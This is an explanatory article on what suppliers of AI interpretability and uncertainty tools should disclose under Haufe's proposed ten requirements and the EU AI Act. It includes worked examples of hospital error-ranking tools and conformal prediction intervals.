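# Requirements for AI interpretability tools: stated purpose, guarantees and empirical evidence

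## What an interpretability tool is and what can be asked of it

An interpretability tool is a method that gives people information about an AI system beyond the system's output and its documentation. This definition closely follows *Requirements on Interpretation Tools for AI Systems* (2025), a short paper that lists ten things a supplier should disclose about such tools. It covers methods that estimate how uncertain an output is as well as those known as "explainable AI". A bank might use a tool to learn how far to trust a credit score, or a hospital to find out which entries in a patient's record influenced a forecast. People want such tools because a large neural network consists of millions or billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from looking at them why a loan application failed. But the tools also make errors, so anyone who relies on one needs to know what it measures and how well.

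### Models, features and the main kinds of tool

Many of these tools work on models trained by supervised machine learning. Such a model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a neural network that predicts whether a patient in critical care will die. Its input variables, called features, are facts such as age and existing illnesses. The training data are the features and known outcomes of past patients. A training algorithm adjusts the parameters until the function's outputs closely match the recorded outcomes. The hospital then gives the network a test input, the record of a new patient whose outcome is not yet known. The model computes $\hat{y} = f_\theta(x)$, where $x$ is the list of features, $\theta$ the parameters and $\hat{y}$ the estimate of the true outcome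 $y$.

Developers attach several kinds of tool to a model like this. An uncertainty estimate gives a range or a probability for the output, such as a risk of death between 10% and 25%. A feature attribution gives each feature a score that supposedly shows its importance to the output, such as 0.4 for age and 0.1 for blood pressure. A logical explanation gives a condition under which the output holds, for instance that the model predicts survival for every patient under 50 with normal blood pressure, whatever else the record contains. A description of internal parts assigns a role to a component of the network, such as a group of artificial neurons that become active when a record shows signs of kidney failure. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) also includes explanations by example, which pick out representative cases from the data.

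*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) suggests treating each tool that explains a finished model simply as a statistic of a function. An attribution method condenses a function far too big to inspect into a short list of numbers, much as an average condenses a large dataset into one. Computing an average doesn't guarantee that it answers the question at hand, and explanations deserve the same caution. Whether their numbers are faithful to the model, or useful to anyone, needs separate evidence. The paper also notes that scientists still misread the p-value as the probability that a hypothesis is true, even though it has a precise definition. People are likely to do worse with an attribution score, which often has no agreed meaning.

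### Correct information and fitness for purpose

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) reviewed researchers' reasons for wanting interpretability and found them "diverse and occasionally discordant". Some wanted grounds for trust, some wanted hints about cause and effect, and others wanted to check that decisions were fair. The available methods often had little to do with these reasons. For example, almost nothing in the published work would have helped people contest a decision about themselves.

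"Trust" in a model can mean several things. If it means confidence that the model will usually be right, a low measured error rate provides that and an explanation adds nothing. It can also mean confidence that the model won't fail once people act on its predictions. Lipton cites a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma. In the records these patients did die less often, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needs urgent care would take away the treatment that had kept them alive, and no error rate measured on past records would reveal this danger. Lipton asks anyone who offers an explanation of a trained model to set a clear objective and show evidence that the explanation achieves it.

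Meeting that demand takes evidence that the tool's information is correct, and separate evidence that the information achieves the stated purpose when people use the tool as instructed. The second property is called fitness for purpose. An invented example shows that one property does not guarantee the other.

Suppose a hospital's model forecasts death or survival for 1,000 patients and gets 39 of them wrong. The doctors have time to recheck 100 forecasts and want help choosing which. Tool A outputs how much the model's risk score would rise if the patient were one year older. Its numbers are exactly right but don't help the doctors choose, because the model's mistakes come from faulty blood pressure sensors and are unrelated to age. Tool B outputs the probability that a forecast is wrong. It gives 60% for 100 of the patients and 20% for the other 900, but the actual error rates are 30% (30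 mistakes) and 1% (9 mistakes). Although Tool B's numbers are far too high, doctors who recheck the 100 patients with the higher number find 30 of the 39 mistakes, compared with about four if they choose patients at random.

Tool B is still adequate for the doctors because they need only the ranking. If the hospital used the same figures to plan how many staff it needs for corrections, it would prepare for 240 wrong forecasts, six times too many. Whether a tool is fit therefore depends on what it is used for. Subhash and colleagues illustrate this with a loan applicant and a scientist. The applicant wants a list of changes that would get the loan approved, and every false entry wastes effort. The scientist, who is searching a model of protein interactions for new leads, can discard false entries but never learns about leads the list omits.

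### Accuracy and precision

A tool's accuracy can only be assessed against a target property, the well-defined quantity or fact that its output is claimed to report. Statisticians call this the estimand. Many tools lack one. Haufe and colleagues give the example of LIME, a popular attribution method that fits a simple model around a single prediction. Its inventors never defined which features it should highlight, so in practice the algorithm became its own definition of importance. Nobody can check such a tool, because no output would count as wrong. Bordt and colleagues raise the same problem by noting that attribution methods all address the question of which features matter, yet give such different answers that they cannot all be measuring the same thing.

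Where a target property exists, a tool resembles a measuring instrument and can be inaccurate or imprecise. Accuracy is how close its output is to the target property on average. Precision is how little its output varies between runs. Suppose the target property is the model's error rate among patients over 80, and the true value is 10%. Two tools estimate it, each drawing a new random sample of records for every run.

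| | Output of five runs (%) | Average (%) | Typical error of a single run (root mean square, points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased tool | 14.9, 15.0, 15.1, 15.0, 15.0 | 15.0 | 5.0 |
| Unstable tool | 2, 18, 7, 13, 10 | 10.0 | 5.4 |

A user who can run a tool only once does slightly better with the biased one. With 100 runs, the unstable tool is better if the user averages the results. The scatter of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so it falls from 5.4 points to about half a point, while the biased tool stays at 15% however often it is run. Bias is also harder to notice than instability, which shows up on the second run. Detecting bias requires a comparison with the true value, and a user who doesn't have that value may well mistake consistent results for correct ones.

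### Proofs, tests and the missing ground truth

A supplier can back a claim about accuracy with a theoretical guarantee, a proved statement that holds whenever its listed assumptions hold. For example, under the square-root rule, the average of *n* independent runs, each with spread σ, has spread σ/√*n*. The proof covers every tool that meets these conditions, including tools that nobody has built yet. It does not apply to a tool that reuses the same batch of records in every run, because those runs are not independent, and the average of 100 of them may be no more accurate than a single run. The proof does not show whether the actual system meets the assumptions, so someone still has to check that.

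Proofs can also show that a task cannot be done with the available information. Haufe and colleagues cite work by Karimi and colleagues showing that algorithmic recourse, which means telling a rejected applicant what to change, in general requires complete knowledge of the causal process that generated the data. Observational data alone cannot provide that knowledge.

The alternative is an empirical test, which runs the tool on a sample of cases where the right answer is known and generalises from the results. If a tool is right in 90 of 100 test cases, the 95% confidence interval for its long-run success rate is roughly 83% to 94%. This estimate applies to future cases that resemble the sample, so it gives no assurance for a hospital with different equipment or much younger patients. However, a test requires no theory of why the tool works, and one well-built counterexample is enough to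 disprove a claim that it always does. Haufe and colleagues want both proofs and tests where possible, because no benchmark covers every real-world configuration and because a proof may be infeasible or have too little bearing on practical use.

Testing requires ground truth, meaning the correct answer to check the output against. A hospital can check a prediction of survival by waiting to see whether the patient lives, but it has no record against which to check an explanation, such as how much the model relied on the patient's age. Researchers therefore create data for which they know the answer. They generate artificial data in which they decide which features carry information about the outcome or, in one benchmark that Haufe and colleagues describe, superimpose artificial lesions on real brain scans.

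This gives the experimenter knowledge of the data, but not necessarily of the model. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network may score well on artificial data by a route its designers did not intend. The built-in answer is then the wrong standard for judging an explanation of that network. Expert judgement can also mislead. A doctor may reject a correct explanation because the model has learned a pattern unknown to medicine, or accept a wrong one because it looks familiar.

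### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) classified evaluations of interpretability tools by how closely they resemble actual use, and most later work has kept this classification.

Application-grounded evaluation tests a tool by having real users do the real task with it. For example, doctors use the tool to diagnose patients, and the experimenter counts how many errors they catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want a comparison with human-written explanations. Application-grounded evaluation gives the strongest evidence that a tool is fit for its purpose, but it is also the most expensive kind to run.

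Human-grounded evaluation uses human participants but simplifies the task so that laypeople can take part. They might choose the better of two explanations, or say how an input would have to change to produce a different output. In forward simulation, they see an input and its explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct.

Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formal measure as a proxy for explanation quality, without involving people. For example, it may count the features in an explanation and treat fewer as better. This is inexpensive, and Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the measure. They also ask that the claim match the evaluation. A developer who claims that shorter explanations lead to better diagnoses would need to test them with doctors.

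*A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Speith and Langer, 2023) points out that tests on the real task also have a weakness. The information in an explanation should improve someone's understanding, and that understanding should serve the goal. A test that measures only the goal does not show which of these steps failed. Success can also mislead, since an explanation may raise trust merely by making an output look justified.

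In practice, few researchers test their methods with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large publication database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had phrases in the title or abstract that suggested human testing. The team read those and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, reported a study with people. That figure is probably too low, because the search covered phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but left out "user study", a very common term for such work. An earlier review of 300 papers from leading conferences, which Suh and colleagues cite, found user evaluations in about one in five. Even so, most of the field relies on formal measures.

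Baer and colleagues used forward simulation to test how much a higher score on a formal measure of correctness helps a user. Their 200 participants saw wavy curves with a highlighted stretch and predicted which of two classes a simulated AI would assign. The class depended on whether the researchers had added a peak or a valley at one place in the curve. Because the researchers had written this rule, they could set exactly how much of the highlight covered the right place. Participants predicted 69% of the decisions when the highlights were fully correct, 62.5% when they were 85% correct, 54% at 70% and 52.5% at 55%. Guessing would give 50%.

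Lowering the correctness of the highlights from 100% to 85% had a statistically inconclusive effect, and lowering it from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference. Even among the 51 people who saw fully correct highlights, only 23 got at least 16 of the 20 test questions right. Asking users whether they understood would have hidden most of this, since 37% of those with the worst highlights agreed that they understood how the AI worked. The experiment used abstract curves and no real model. Every participant got some explanation, so the results don't show how any of these groups would compare with people who had none.

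## A proposed list of requirements and the European AI Act

In March 2025, Stefan Haufe, of the Technical University of Berlin and Germany's national metrology institute, posted *Requirements on Interpretation Tools for AI Systems* as a suggestion for the committees writing European standards on AI. He wrote it because the EU's AI Act refers to interpretability tools but does not specify how good they must be. Under his proposal, suppliers would state what a tool measures, how well it does so and what users should do with the result, which is roughly what a metrologist expects for any measuring instrument.

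### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act has been in force since August 2024, and its most detailed duties concern "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as scoring loan applicants or sorting job applications. Others are because they are regulated products, or safety components of such products, that need a third-party check before sale, as many medical devices do. The party that supplies a system is its provider, and the party that uses it, such as a bank or a hospital, is its deployer.

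The transparency rules on the European Commission's *Article 13* page require a provider to make a high-risk system transparent enough "to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions for use must state how accurate the system is and, "where applicable", describe its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The human oversight rules on the European Commission's *Article 14* page require the provider to enable the people who supervise the system to interpret its output correctly, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available".

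Haufe concludes that the Act does not strictly mandate interpretability tools, and the wording supports this. The Act requires that the overseer be able to interpret the output correctly, and it mentions tools only as an example of what might help, if they are available. The provider of a simple scoring model could probably meet this requirement with a clear manual and a day's training.

Neither Article requires a separate accuracy figure for a tool that comes with the system. Someone could argue that a misleading tool breaches Article 14, because an overseer who trusts it won't interpret the system's output correctly. But a regulator who agreed would still need a way to tell which tools are misleading.

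Article 14 also obliges providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A persuasive explanation can strengthen this bias. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) says that many common assumptions about how people monitor automated decisions are too optimistic, and warns that oversight designed around these assumptions can harm people.

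### A postponed deadline and unfinished standards

As of December 2026, neither Article applies yet. The duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for high-risk uses and a year later for regulated products, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The legislators cited late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The rules will apply to the bank's credit score from December 2027, and to the hospital's forecast of patient deaths from August 2028 if it counts as a medical device that needs a third-party check.

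If a provider lawfully puts even one unit of a system on the market before the new deadline, that unit and later ones of the same type and model are exempt as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A bank that installs a scoring system in November 2027 could then run it for years without either Article applying. Systems intended for public authorities lose this exemption in August 2030. By August 2027, the Commission must also specify where existing product law protects people well enough that some of the Act's requirements, possibly including Articles 13 and 14, can be relaxed.

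Harmonised standards matter here because they would supply detail that the Act lacks. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) cites an earlier analysis which found the Act's rules too abstract to yield specific metrics for explainability. Once the EU's Official Journal has published a harmonised standard, a system developed in line with it has a legal "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, according to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre.

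The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing these documents. The one most relevant to interpretability tools is the draft on human oversight, *AI trustworthiness framework*, which the German Institute for Standardization (DIN) published in English in August 2026. Its clause "Interpretation of outputs and interpretation tools" takes up about one page of 29, and the clause's two subheadings concern support and training material for the people who interpret outputs. Another heading in the draft covers testing for automation bias, but none mentions the accuracy of a tool. The headings may not reflect everything in the clause, but one page leaves little room for anything like Haufe's ten items. A companion draft covers transparency, and StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry describes its scope only as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance.

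According to DIN, the public could comment on the oversight draft until 7 October 2026. To speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the formal vote if the response to a draft is positive and deal with the comments in the next version. An objection that the oversight draft neglects the accuracy of tools may therefore have to wait until then. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Act gives 2026 as the expected year for the first finished standards, which the Commission must then review.

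In the meantime, Spain's AI authority, AESIA (2025), has issued a guideline on human oversight. ISO/IEC (2025) has also published an international specification on explainability, but following it does not bring the presumption of conformity.

### Five purposes

Haufe's proposal starts from what a deployer might do with a tool, and gives five examples:

1. Reject or correct data. A tool might reveal that a batch of training scans came from a faulty machine.
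2. Reject or correct a model, for instance because it relies on a misleading correlation or treats a group unfairly.
3. Reject, double-check or correct individual outputs, perhaps because the input differs too much from the training data.
4. Select inputs or features for closer inspection, for instance to find out whether a sensor reading contains noise.
5. Recommend which features of a case someone should change in the real world.

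Each of these purposes ends in an action, so an observer can check whether the tool helped. The list leaves out "understanding the model" and "building trust", which is probably wise given how many meanings Lipton found for them. It is written from the deployer's side, but it is open-ended, so a rejected loan applicant who wants to contest the decision could add that purpose.

The fifth purpose combines predicting how the model's output would change with predicting how the real outcome would change, and the two need different evidence. For example, closing three unused credit cards may raise an applicant's credit score without making the applicant more likely to repay the loan. Similarly, Haufe and colleagues note that treating a symptom can change a model's output without affecting the underlying disease. A tool that examines only the model can support predictions about the model's output,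 but predicting the real outcome also requires knowledge of causes in the world.

### The ten items

The requirements apply when a provider supplies a tool and recommends it for assessing or assuring the quality of an AI system. This leaves a loophole, because a provider could supply a tool without recommending it. In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. Seven of the items are requirements. The right-hand column below gives a typical failure that each item would help prevent.

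| Item | Status | What the provider supplies | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| i | shall | The tool's intended purpose | A deployer uses the tool for a decision it does not suit |
| ii | shall | The meaning of the output, as a well-defined property of the system | Each reader gives the same score a different meaning |
| iii | shall | A sound argument that leads from the information to the purpose | The information is correct but useless |
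| iv | shall | Technical constraints, including assumptions about the model and data | The tool produces normal-looking numbers where its assumptions fail |
| v | shall | Expected accuracy and precision, for the information and for the purpose | Nobody can tell a good tool from a bad one |
| vi | shall | Instructions on when and how to use the tool and how to act on its output | Staff see a warning and don't know what to do |
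| vii | shall | A risk assessment with possible failures and their consequences | An error in the tool leads to a wrong decision about a person |
| viii | should | The technical specification, or a reference to it | Outsiders cannot reproduce the tool |
| ix | should | Details of the experiments behind item v | A flattering test escapes scrutiny |
| x | should | Derivations of any theoretical guarantees | A proof contains a gap or a hidden assumption |

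The hospital's Tool B is an example of how to fill in this form. Its purpose (item i) is to choose 100 of 1,000 forecasts for the doctors to recheck. Its output (item ii) is the estimated probability that each forecast is wrong. The argument (item iii) is that mistakes are more common where this probability is higher, so the doctors will find more of them by rechecking the forecasts where it is highest. Writing this argument down shows that it is missing a step, because the doctors must also recognise a mistake when they see one.

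Under item iv, the supplier would have to disclose that the tool learned its ranking while certain blood pressure sensors were faulty. If the hospital replaces them, the ranking may stop working. In the instructions (item vi), the supplier would tell doctors to recheck the 100 highest-ranked patients and managers not to plan staffing from the same figures. The risk assessment (item vii) would cover the nine mistakes among the 900 patients whom nobody rechecks. A doctor might take a low number to mean that the forecast is right and ignore other signs that it is wrong.

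A supplier can satisfy most of the other items by documenting the tool honestly, even if the tool is poor. But item ii also requires the tool's output to correspond to a well-defined property, and some popular tools, including LIME, cannot meet this condition.

Item iii is also difficult for many feature attribution methods. A sound model may use a feature that has nothing to do with the disease just to cancel noise in another feature. But when a model gives a high score to a feature that experts know is unrelated to the disease, users of these methods tend to conclude that the model is faulty.

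### The double demand in item v

Item v requires separate figures for how accurately and precisely the tool provides correct information and how accurately and precisely it serves its purpose. The provider can support these figures with theoretical guarantees, tests on large and representative sets of inputs, or both. In Haufe's example, which concerns only the information, a tool that outputs 95% intervals should come with evidence that they contain the true value about 95% of the time.

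Tool B would get a bad mark for its inflated probabilities and a good one for its purpose, since it leads the doctors to 30 of the 39 mistakes, or 77%. Although the test covered 1,000 patients, this percentage is based on only the 39 mistakes, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 62% to 87%. Narrowing the interval to five points either side would take roughly 270 mistakes, or about 7,000 patients at the same error rate. A test can therefore be large enough to check one half of item v but too small to check the other.

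A theoretical guarantee is possible here too. Let $p_i$ be the true probability that forecast $i$ is wrong. If the doctors recheck a set $S$ of 100 patients, the expected number of mistakes in the set is

$$\sum_{i \in S} p_i .$$

The 100 patients with the highest values of $p_i$ give the largest possible sum. Any tool that ranks the patients in the right order therefore provably serves its purpose of making the best possible selection, even if all its probabilities are far too high.

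However, the hospital needs doctors to catch mistakes, and the proof counts every mistake they look at, whether or not they catch it. If a doctor who rechecks a wrong forecast $i$ recognises the error with probability $d_i$, the expected number of mistakes caught is $\sum_{i \in S} p_i d_i$. Only a test with doctors can show how large $d_i$ is. If faulty sensor readings look normal and doctors spot only one error in ten, they would catch about three of the 30 mistakes, even though the tool ranked the patients well.

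For this reason, item v is too lenient for tools that depend on a person to achieve their purpose. It lets a provider choose a guarantee alone, and its description of tests mentions representative inputs but not representative users. Item ix is also weak because it is only a recommendation. A provider would have to report the 77% but not which hospital it came from or whether any doctor took part. Making item ix a requirement would easily fix this.

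### Earlier templates and a process for developing tools

Haufe's list partly builds on DIN SPEC 92001-3, a German pre-standard from 2023 on explainability over the life cycle of an AI system. Earlier proposals include the "explainability fact sheets" that Kacper Sokol and Peter Flach proposed in 2020, which describe an explanation method under five headings: functional, operational, usability, safety and validation. In the same year, Francis Rhys Ward and Ibrahim Habli published a template associated with the University of York's work on safety-critical systems. Developers can use it to argue that a model is interpretable enough for its setting because the method and format of the explanations suit the audience, time and place.

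The fact sheets are broader than Haufe's list and work well for comparing methods. The York template resembles item iii, since both require an argument tied to a particular use. Haufe's list differs from both in requiring two sets of accuracy figures. Haufe and colleagues find the German pre-standard and the fact sheets too abstract, because neither gives concrete rules for particular uses. Some of that criticism also applies to the ten items, which specify what a supplier should disclose but not how a supplier with nothing good to disclose could build a better tool.

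Haufe and colleagues offer such advice in the form of a six-step process. They object to the usual practice of inventing an algorithm first and then demonstrating it on selected datasets, which lets developers pick the examples where it happens to look good. Their process begins with the user. Advice for rejected loan applicants, which they also discuss, can illustrate the steps:

1. Assess what information people need, through interviews, questionnaires or panels. The applicant wants to know what to change to get the loan.
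2. Turn the need into a formal problem. Karimi and colleagues defined it as finding the smallest intervention that changes the model's decision, given a causal model of how a change in one feature affects the others.
3. Design a method that solves this problem.
4. Analyse the method mathematically against the formal requirements.
5. Test it on data for which the correct answer is known.
6. Improve other qualities, such as robustness.

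In symbols, step 2 might be to find the action $a$ with the lowest cost $c(a)$ such that $f(x_a)$ is an approval, where $x_a$ is the applicant's record after the action has had all its effects. For example, a higher salary may also raise savings, so $x_a$ has to include both changes. This precise formulation made it possible to prove how much causal knowledge a general solution needs. Karimi and colleagues then developed methods that work with only part of that knowledge, under weaker assumptions.

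The first step often produces several problems rather than the expected one. A regulator may ask whether a hiring model uses race unfairly, a doctor may ask whether a diagnosis relies on a biologically irrelevant feature, and a developer may ask which features the model could do without. Haufe and colleagues conclude that no single explanation can answer all three questions. They leave robustness until last, which makes sense because a robust tool can still give the same wrong answer every time.

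The ten items are strongest on whether people who use the tool achieve their purpose, but no step in the process checks this. Step 5 only checks the tool's information against known answers. Haufe and colleagues have reasons to be wary of human judgement, and they cite research in which people accepted an AI's recommendations whether or not they were correct. But that finding is also a reason to measure what users do. To satisfy item v, a developer would need to add a user trial as a seventh step.

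### How good is good enough?

The ten items contain no numerical thresholds, so a supplier could disclose a result as poor as that of the worst highlights in Baer and colleagues' experiment and still satisfy item v.

Haufe could reply that such a tool would fail item iii, since nobody can soundly argue that it serves its purpose. A universal threshold would also make little sense. Finding 77% of the mistakes is excellent if the hospital would otherwise recheck 100 patients at random and find 10%, but alarming if the hospital plans to abolish its other checks. Similarly, Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider to state a figure for the accuracy of the AI system itself but doesn't prescribe one.

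This reply is reasonable, but it leaves the deployer to work out whether the figure is good. Requiring a comparison would help more than setting a threshold. Haufe and colleagues describe studies that compare people who have the AI's output and an explanation with people who have only the output, people working unaided, and the AI on its own. A growing number of these studies find no link between explanations and better joint performance. If item v required results both with and without the tool, deployers could see whether the tool helps.

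### Can anyone prove that a definition is the right one?

Haufe and colleagues concede that nobody can formally validate a formal problem statement. A proof can show that a tool meets a definition, but not that the definition captures what the user wanted.

Suppose a radiologist asks which parts of a scan matter for a diagnosis, and a developer translates this as "regions that are statistically associated with the diagnosis". If one hospital prints a small mark on every scan from its cancer ward, a tool that highlights the mark meets the developer's definition. The tool would not help a radiologist who is looking for a tumour, but it would help an engineer who suspects that the model has learned a shortcut.

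As a remedy, Haufe and colleagues propose that people from several disciplines and professions assess the need and write the definition together until they agree. Their agreement would not prove the definition right, since they may all overlook the same problem. But a radiologist can object to a written definition, whereas an algorithm without one leaves the choice hidden in its code. The second half of item v provides a further check. If a tool is accurate by its own definition and radiologists still do no better with it, the definition is a likely reason.

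### Coherence instead of correctness

A more basic objection is that people don't need explanations that are guaranteed to be correct. In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) call an explanation successful if it gives the user a coherent mental model of the AI, one that further observations of its behaviour do not contradict. Explaining is a back-and-forth process in which the user revises the mental model when a contradiction appears. They consider correctness useful for coherence but not necessary. They doubt that an explanation can be both readable and completely faithful to a complex AI system, and they point out that people constantly accept explanations from one another without any guarantee.

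Their analysis also shows how correct information can mislead. In their example, debris covers the camera of a self-driving car, and the software reads a 20 km/h sign as 50. The car speeds up, a hidden bump throws it off the road and it hits a wall. Someone who hears only that the software misread the sign may conclude that it cannot read such signs. Jacovi and colleagues examined a wide variety of explanation methods and found that each left out at least one part of a causal story like this, which users may then fill in wrongly. A supplier who states what an output means under item ii should therefore check that users understand it the same way.

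Coherence may well be enough for a user who only wants to anticipate what the model will do in familiar cases, but it is not enough for someone who has to decide whether to reject the model. In the earlier example of the scans with the printed mark, a doctor who believes that the model detects tumours will see nothing to contradict this as long as the mark and the tumours appear together. The belief fails when the hospital sends the model scans from a ward that doesn't print the mark, and by then patients may have received wrong diagnoses. An accurate tool could have revealed the problem earlier.

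Leue and colleagues move in the opposite direction from Jacovi and colleagues. They compared four earlier definitions, all of which define an explanation by whether it makes something understandable to its audience. After analysing what explainable systems require in practice, they propose adding correctness to the definition.

The two positions are fairly close, because a claim of coherence can also be tested. Jacovi and colleagues accept an explanation as "correct enough" once a sufficient search has found no contradiction, and they leave it to society or regulators to decide how long to search. The result can be quantified statistically. If a user's picture of the model has matched its behaviour in 300 randomly chosen cases, contradictions occur in at most about 1% of similar cases, with 95% confidence. A supplier could report this in Haufe's form by defining the target property as the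 share of the model's decisions that users predict correctly, and by stating under item v how many users and cases the test included.

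## Prediction intervals as a worked specification

A prediction interval is a range around a model's output that should contain the true value with a stated frequency, such as 95%. It is a good test case for the ten items in *Requirements on Interpretation Tools for AI Systems* because its target property is clear and statisticians have proved a guarantee about it.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who tells a patient how much a drug will probably lower their blood pressure, such as by 10 to 15 mmHg. Suppose a hospital has a model that predicts this drop, and the supplier adds a tool that puts a 95% interval around each prediction. The hospital wants to use the intervals to decide which predictions a doctor should check.

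### From past errors to an interval

The supplier could use split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain for practitioners. The method works with any model. It needs calibration cases, which here are past patients whose outcomes the hospital knows and whom the developers did not use to train the model. With $n$ such patients and a permitted error rate $\alpha$ (0.05 for a 95% interval), the steps are:

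1. Apply the trained model $f$ to each calibration patient and record the absolute error $S_i = |y_i - f(x_i)|$.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Take the error at position $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call it $\hat{q}$.
4. For a new patient with record $x$, output the interval from $f(x) - \hat{q}$ to $f(x) + \hat{q}$.

With 99 calibration patients, $k$ is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the half-width is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 12 mmHg and the model predicts a fall of 15, the interval runs from 3 to 27. With fewer than 19 calibration patients, $k$ is larger than $n$, and the only interval with a 95% guarantee is infinitely wide.

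The guarantee is that the interval $C(X_{n+1})$ for a new patient contains the true outcome $Y_{n+1}$ with at least the chosen probability:

$$P\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\big) \geq 1 - \alpha .$$

Statisticians call this probability the coverage. The guarantee holds even for a very inaccurate model, though its intervals will be very wide. The guarantee requires only that the calibration patients and the new patient are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. Patients drawn independently at random from a single population are exchangeable.

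The proof is short. Add the new patient's error to the 99 calibration errors. The developers trained the model on none of these 100 patients, so their errors are exchangeable too, and the new error is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. The interval contains the true value exactly when the new error is no larger than the 95th smallest calibration error. That happens when the new error is among the 95 smallest of the 100, which has a probability of 95/100. (This assumes no ties, which can only increase coverage.)

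### How close to 95%?

The probability in the proof averages over all the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn, but the hospital calibrates once and keeps the resulting $\hat{q}$. If its 99 patients happened to be easy to predict, the intervals will be too narrow for later patients.

Angelopoulos and Bates give the exact distribution of coverage for a fixed calibration set, a result due to Vladimir Vovk, one of the inventors of conformal prediction. For 99 patients it is a Beta(95, 5) distribution, with a mean of 95% and a standard deviation of

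$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{101}} \approx 2.2 \text{ percentage points.}$$

About one in ten hospitals that calibrated this way would have true coverage below 92%, and one in 40 would be below 90%. With 999 calibration patients, the standard deviation of true coverage falls to 0.7 percentage points.

To measure the coverage of its own intervals, the hospital needs further patients with known outcomes. If the true coverage is 95%, a test on 1,000 patients has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.95 \times 0.05 / 1000}$, or 0.7 percentage points, so the measured coverage will usually be within about 1.4 points of the true value. Reducing this margin to half a point would take about 7,300 patients.

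A test result of 93% would be no reason to suspect a bug, since an unlucky calibration set can easily lower coverage by two points. But it would be good evidence that the hospital's own intervals cover less than 95% of its patients. To find bugs, Angelopoulos and Bates recommend splitting the data into calibration and test cases many times at random and checking that the average coverage is close to the target. A supplier who reports only this average has shown that the method works, but the hospital still doesn't know whether its own $\hat{q}$ gives the target coverage.

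### A first draft of the specification

The supplier could now fill in the ten items like this:

| Item | Draft entry |
|---|---|
| i. Purpose | Decide which predictions a doctor should check |
| ii. Meaning of the output | A range that contains the true fall in blood pressure for 95% of patients |
| iii. Argument | Wide intervals mark doubtful predictions, so doctors should check those |
| iv. Assumptions | New patients are exchangeable with the calibration patients |
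| v. Accuracy of the information | 95% on average, by proof; measured coverage on 1,000 patients, give or take 1.4 points |
| v. Accuracy for the purpose | No figure yet |
| vi. Instructions | Check the widest intervals first; recalibrate after a change in the model, the drug or the equipment |
| vii. Risks | The true value lies outside the interval and nobody notices |
| viii to x. Technical details | The algorithm, the test data and the proof |

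The argument under item iii is wrong for this tool. Every patient gets an interval 24 mmHg wide, so there are no widest intervals to check. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes the output of this version as "a band of constant width".

A common fix is to divide each calibration error by $u(x)$, an estimate of how hard the case is, such as the disagreement among several models. The interval becomes $f(x) \pm \hat{q}\,u(x)$, which is wider for cases estimated to be harder. The proof still works because it uses only the ranks of the scores, so it would also work if $u(x)$ were a random positive number. The widths would then be unrelated to difficulty.

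Angelopoulos and Bates consider it essential that hard cases get wider intervals, but warn that the coverage guarantee does not ensure this. One of their checks measures coverage separately for narrow and wide intervals. If the narrow ones miss the true value 15% of the time, doctors who don't review the predictions for those patients will overlook many bad ones.

### Ninety-five per cent of whom?

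The entry under item ii needs a correction too, because the guarantee is an average over patients. Coverage of 97% for nine tenths of them and 77% for the rest still averages 95%. For a group that is a share $\pi$ of all patients, the guarantee implies only that coverage is at least $1 - \alpha/\pi$. For 95% intervals, that minimum is 50% for a tenth of the patients and zero for a twentieth. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that applied papers sometimes call these intervals "personalized", which is a mistake.

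A test on 1,000 patients would include only about 100 from a group that makes up a tenth of patients. The margin of error for that group is about 4 percentage points if its true coverage is 95%, and 8 points if it is 77%. The test would reveal coverage of 77% but could easily miss coverage of 91%.

Vovk, and later Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that no method can give a useful guarantee of 95% coverage for every individual input without assumptions about the data. As Barber and colleagues restate the theorem, a method with this guarantee must produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input, except those that recur with positive probability, such as a record that contains only sex and blood group.

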